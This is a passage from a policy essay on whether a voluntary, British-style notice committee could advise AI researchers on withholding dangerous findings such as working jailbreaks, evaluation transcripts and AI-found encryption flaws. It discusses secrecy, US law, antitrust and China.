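A pretraining loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results and whose effects pretraining loss cannot measure. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the time to find better ways to train.

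The companies' figures aren't comparable either, because each company tests its models on its own private code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic also divides text into more tokens. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the models' losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this part of the problem, but the test text would still be private, and it can't simply be published, for the same reason that Dyno's RNA sequences can't.

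These are good objections to using loss as the only limit, but weak reasons not to publish it. Without the figures, outsiders could not have seen that o3 and GPT-4o had nearly the same loss but very different abilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other things to track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. All three would help show the public how fast development is moving without revealing a training recipe.

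Someone still has to check the numbers, and the Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's proposals name no outside verifier. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to its own risk teams'. If those evaluators also kept a secret test text and ran every company's models on it, the results could be compared across companies. A company that sets its own test will be tempted to change it as it nears the limit.

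## Would a notice committee work for AI?

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told American officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that could break encryption. They had not broken the codes that protect bank transfers and private messages, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work. It is unclear whether all of them did, but the secret held for months. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

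This was voluntary restraint over a dangerous AI finding, with no committee or published rules. Keeping quiet was easier than deciding what to tell the public. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, add that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a notice the NSA issued alone that day called the discoveries "a significant threat". Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply that week.

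On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm people with a joint statement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies' researchers had found the encryption weaknesses independently, and that the companies had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". The statement named no algorithm, and the companies will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, according to the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

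It is easy to defend withholding the methods but harder to defend withholding the dates, which would show how long one laboratory took to rediscover what another had found. If nobody names the algorithm, people who run vulnerable systems have to guess which ones to replace first. The NSA is also an awkward partner, since a code-breaking agency could benefit from weaknesses that nobody else knows about, although it told people to upgrade, which would reduce that benefit.

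### Earlier proposals

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would create a clearinghouse for evidence that a model can do something dangerous. Developers and others who found such evidence would report it to a coordinator, either voluntarily or under a legal duty, and the coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to people who could prepare defences. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI told the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form a narrower, voluntary "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry to find and fix software flaws (CGTN, 2026).

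The Partnership on AI came closer to the British model when it suggested a pool of experts who could advise researchers on difficult publication decisions. Strict non-disclosure agreements would reassure companies that the experts would not leak research to competitors. The Partnership also described how restraint can go wrong. A competitor may launch the same system while a careful laboratory is still working on safeguards. A researcher may lose credit for a discovery because there is nowhere to register it without publishing. A company may also use responsible publication as an excuse to protect its intellectual property.

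### A possible design

An AI committee could combine that pool of experts with the British rules. It might start with four standing notices, each asking authors to get advice before they publish:

1. Working jailbreaks that get serious help with weapons or cyberattacks.
2. Questions, transcripts and outputs from dangerous-capability evaluations that could themselves help an attacker.
3. Unfixed flaws that AI has found in widely used software or encryption.
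4. Cheap methods that give a model dangerous abilities out of proportion to its general improvement.

The last is the hardest to word, because almost any better training method makes a model more dangerous as well as more useful. It would cover a recipe for turning a free model into a competent virologist, but not a general advance in reasoning. The committee would therefore do little to slow AI overall, which would have disappointed Kosoy.

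Suppose the committee had 17 members: five from AI developers (at least one of which releases open-weight models), five academics and independent researchers, three from journals, conferences and preprint servers, and four officials. In Britain the officials usually want secrecy and the press wants to publish, so the press veto is an effective check. AI developers have mixed interests, since they publish findings but also benefit when awkward ones stay private. A new notice should therefore need the consent of most of the eight members from research and publishing. The chair should come from outside both government and the industry.

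The adviser would need to read an unpublished paper and judge within days whether the method is new, whether it works and who could use it. Few people can do this, and many of them work for AI developers or hope to. Three advisers with different specialities could share the work. They could be paid well and barred from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave. They would also keep the list of vetted people who may see withheld details, which nobody was able to do in the bird-flu dispute.

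An author would send only what the adviser needed to see. The adviser would reply within five working days, naming the passages to cut, and the author would decide whether to cut them. If the adviser did not reply in time, the author could publish. The adviser could not tell the police, a regulator or a rival what the author had sent unless the case met a written threshold, such as an imminent danger to life. The British system has no such threshold.

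Each request to withhold a finding would lapse once the finding was widely available. The adviser should publish examples of what counts as widely available, since code that thousands of people have downloaded makes a finding much easier to get than an obscure forum post does. Each request would expire after 90 days, or sooner for a jailbreak of a hosted model, unless the adviser renewed it with fresh reasons. Some biological details might stay private for years, but the adviser would have to defend that decision every three months. An author could publish a hash of the paper on the first day to protect their claim to have made the discovery first.

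An author who disagreed with the committee could appeal to a panel of three people, whose answer would still be only advice. The author would choose one member, the committee would choose another, and those two would choose the third. The cryptographers of 1981 had no say in who heard their appeals.

Twice a year the committee would publish the number of requests, who made them, what the adviser asked for, and whether authors agreed fully, partly or not at all. The British digests leave out these outcomes. The committee should also count how many withheld findings later appeared elsewhere, and how soon, which would provide the first real evidence of how long AI findings stay secret.

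### How AI compares with the older cases

| | British notices | US fission papers, 1940 | US cryptography, 1980s | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers | Some large newsrooms, many small ones | A few American journals | A few dozen researchers | A few leading developers, thousands of researchers |
| Shared interests | Editors don't want to get anyone killed | Fear of a German bomb | Weak, since researchers and the NSA wanted different things | Mixed, since developers also compete |
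| Legal backing | None for notices, but secrecy laws exist | None at first, then wartime secrecy | None, but officials threatened to use export law | None for most findings, but export controls on some models |
| National reach | Britain | United States | United States | No system covers both the US and China |
| Speed of rediscovery | Slow for a name, fast for an event abroad | Months for plutonium | Uncertain | Weeks for some flaws, months for many abilities |
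| Can an author remove one detail? | Usually | Sometimes, such as a measurement | Often, though the NSA also had three papers withdrawn | Usually for jailbreaks and evaluations, rarely for capability methods |

AI looks worse than the British case in nearly every row. The DSMA Committee attributes Britain's unusual arrangement to national culture and a preference for voluntary agreements, so copying the rules may not reproduce the behaviour. But the bottom row suggests that a committee could help with some findings even if it fails with others. A tester can announce that a model gave dangerous answers without printing them, but a paper on a better training method usually has no comparable detail to leave out.

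### How many people can keep a secret

The number of people who know a secret matters even when all of them are trustworthy. If each of n holders independently keeps quiet with probability p, the chance that all of them do is pⁿ. With p at 0.99:

| Holders | Chance that nobody talks |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.94 |
| 17 | 0.84 |
| 69 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.007 |

Seventeen committee members would probably keep a secret that 500 researchers would almost certainly leak. For the 500 to do as well as the 17, each would need to be about 30 times less likely to talk. This is a good reason for the advisers to handle cases alone, as they do in Britain, instead of showing every paper to the whole committee. Everyone who knows the secret counts as a holder, so a company that shares a method with 80 of its engineers adds 80 holders.

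The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, which is rarely true because colleagues share training, an employer and often grievances. If everyone has a one percent chance of talking, the chance that all 17 keep quiet could be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.99, depending on how closely their decisions are linked. For 500 people the range is from zero to 0.99, so the bottom row of the table could be much too pessimistic about a disciplined group. It could also be too optimistic, because nobody has measured the one percent, and the formula ignores theft and independent rediscovery. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had both kept their encryption findings secret, a third laboratory could have found the same weaknesses.

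### Could a preprint server check papers?

Most AI papers appear first on preprint servers, where authors post work before peer review, so a server might be a convenient place to stop dangerous ones. The largest in the field, arXiv, received more than 20,000 submissions a month in 2024. If that volume has since doubled, arXiv now receives about 40,000 a month.

That would be about 1,300 papers a day across all its subjects. Reading each for 15 minutes would take around 70 full-time staff. Software could screen the papers first, but if it wrongly flagged one percent of harmless papers, the advisers would get about 400 false alarms a month. The British secretary and his deputies deal with about nine requests a month.

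Even a perfect filter would not stop authors from publishing elsewhere. The Brown students who copied GPT-2 needed only a website, not a journal, and an author rejected by a server can post the paper on a personal page the same day. A server's submission form could still include a question about whether the paper falls under one of the notices, along with the adviser's address. The server could also offer to hold a paper privately with its original date, much as Weisskopf wanted physics journals to do in 1939. Both measures would help only authors who want to be careful.

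### What happens when an author refuses

In Britain, a minister can go to court when an editor rejects a request. American courts are much less willing to stop publication in advance, and the government's best-known attempt to censor a technical article failed.

In early 1979 a professor who had received a draft of Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article passed it to the Department of Energy. Officials offered to help rewrite it, but the magazine, *The Progressive*, refused. On 26 March Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication. He compared the technical details to wartime troop movements, which earlier courts had said the government could keep out of print. Warren could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly lets the government ask for an injunction.

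The injunction bound the magazine, but other people could repeat Morland's research. A researcher found sensitive reports on weapon design, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, wrote his own account of the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, before any higher court had ruled on the injunction, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

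Prosecutors would have a weaker case against an AI paper, because no statute makes AI research "born secret". The Justice Department concluded in 1978 that export rules could not lawfully stop academic papers on cryptography. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government may not use threats to coerce private companies into suppressing speech on its behalf.

An American notice committee would therefore have to work without much legal force, at least for independent researchers. They could ignore it more easily, but they might also trust it more, since a researcher who called the adviser would have less reason to fear an injunction than Rusbridger had. A company, however, may not feel free to refuse a polite request from government officials, because the government used export controls to take Anthropic's models away from foreign users in June 2026.

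### Antitrust

A committee on which rivals discuss what to withhold could also look like a cartel. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed national class. The case rests largely on the events of 12 September, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). That day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

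The suit may well fail, because four executives agreeing in public is not obviously a contract. But company lawyers have to take it seriously, and a formal committee would leave better evidence of an agreement than a day of social media posts.

The antitrust risk depends on what the committee covers. Keeping a jailbreak quiet until developers have fixed it hardly affects what customers can buy, but a promise by competitors to withhold better training methods might. This is another reason to keep ordinary capability research out of the notices. The adviser could reduce the risk by dealing with each author separately and never telling one developer what another had withheld. Some risk would remain, because American courts have found illegal agreements among competitors who coordinated only through an intermediary.

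Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies need not wait for one. Regulators could publish guidance instead of granting an exemption. Guidance would be enough for cautious companies if only the government could sue, but it wouldn't stop subscribers from suing. In 2015, Congress granted an exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats, and a similar one for jailbreaks, unfixed flaws and dangerous test results seems reasonable. The new exemption should not cover agreements to slow down research, which customers ought to be able to challenge.

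### Building on the White House accord

The companies already have one forum. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord asks each company for internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but none of these measures deals with what a company publishes. Company representatives will also meet regularly to set standards (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

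On 3 December the companies agreed to appoint their safety teams and auditors by the end of the month. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. At the same meeting, the companies and officials repeated the government's assessment of the encryption discoveries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. So the group is already discussing dangerous findings, and it is small enough to keep a secret.

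It would make a poor notice committee as it stands. It has nobody from universities or journals, and Microsoft and Amazon have not signed. Jay Clayton, who chairs the government's side, is the director of national intelligence and oversees the NSA. The British committee's chair is also an official, but the press has a majority on that committee and a veto.

The administration also prefers to keep its rules private. The June order set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). According to the Center for American Progress, officials reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs full access to the framework and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. VandeHei reports that the administration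 has rejected or pulled back several models, and likens the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

Researchers can only follow notices they are allowed to read. The National Academy of Sciences would be a better host than the White House. Breit's committee worked under the Academy's research council, and in 1980 it took another non-government body, the American Council on Education, to bring cryptographers and the NSA together. The accord's signatories could fill the developers' seats, and officials could attend without running the meetings.

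### China and open-weight models

Chinese developers release the best open-weight models, and an American committee could not ask them for anything. Joliot's refusal was enough to end Szilard's pact in 1939, and several Chinese laboratories could end an AI pact the same way.

They can also learn without reading American papers. American officials accuse some of them of distillation, which a notice on publication can't prevent because the copier learns from the model's answers. American developers are sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This shows that rivals can cooperate through an intermediary when they all stand to gain, but it gives less reason to expect cooperation on findings that one of them would rather exploit. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite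 against open models* (2026) reports that some advocates fear treating distillation as theft could end up restricting open-weight models in general, including those built independently. Giving open-weight developers a seat on the committee would make it harder for their competitors to use the notices to restrict open-weight models.

The committee's lack of reach in China matters most for capability methods, because the most likely user is a rival laboratory. It matters less for instructions that would help a terrorist, since Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to keep those from spreading, and a would-be poisoner in the United States probably isn't relying on Chinese research papers.

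In September 2026 the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could carry an urgent warning that an agent has escaped or that a common program has a serious flaw. It is badly suited to requests for silence, because a request would reveal to the other side what to look for. Intelligence officials already worry that China could steal the companies' encryption work, so they are unlikely to send Beijing a request about it. They could safely share the standing notices, which would be public anyway, and Chinese journals might choose to adopt the one on evaluations. Anything stronger would need a treaty, which could go far beyond a voluntary system. *Article IX*, part of a draft treaty on AI, suggests that countries might explore extending the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence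 at humanity's expense.

### The best arguments on each side

The best reason to set up a committee is that companies already redact their own reports and discuss unpublished discoveries with officials in private. A committee would add written rules, expiry dates on secrecy and figures that outsiders could check. It would also help people who have nobody to ask, such as a graduate student who finds a jailbreak that works on six companies' models. It would cost little, and it wouldn't need to catch everything. British editors still use the DSMA Committee's system, although the committee concedes that it has "never been wholly effective".

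However, the committee might get very little work and lapse, as Australia's did. If it succeeded, its office would hold the most useful collection of dangerous findings anywhere, and spies would want it. The advisers could reduce that risk by deleting papers after each case and keeping only hashes. Davida's worry that voluntary review would lead to compulsory controls also applies.

A more serious danger is that the committee would make self-serving secrecy look respectable. A company with an embarrassing test result could ask for advice, withhold the whole result and tell reporters that it had consulted the committee. The adviser would have seen only what the company chose to send. This excuse would become more convincing as people came to trust the committee. One remedy would be to publish how often each company kept a finding secret after the adviser found nothing in it that needed withholding.
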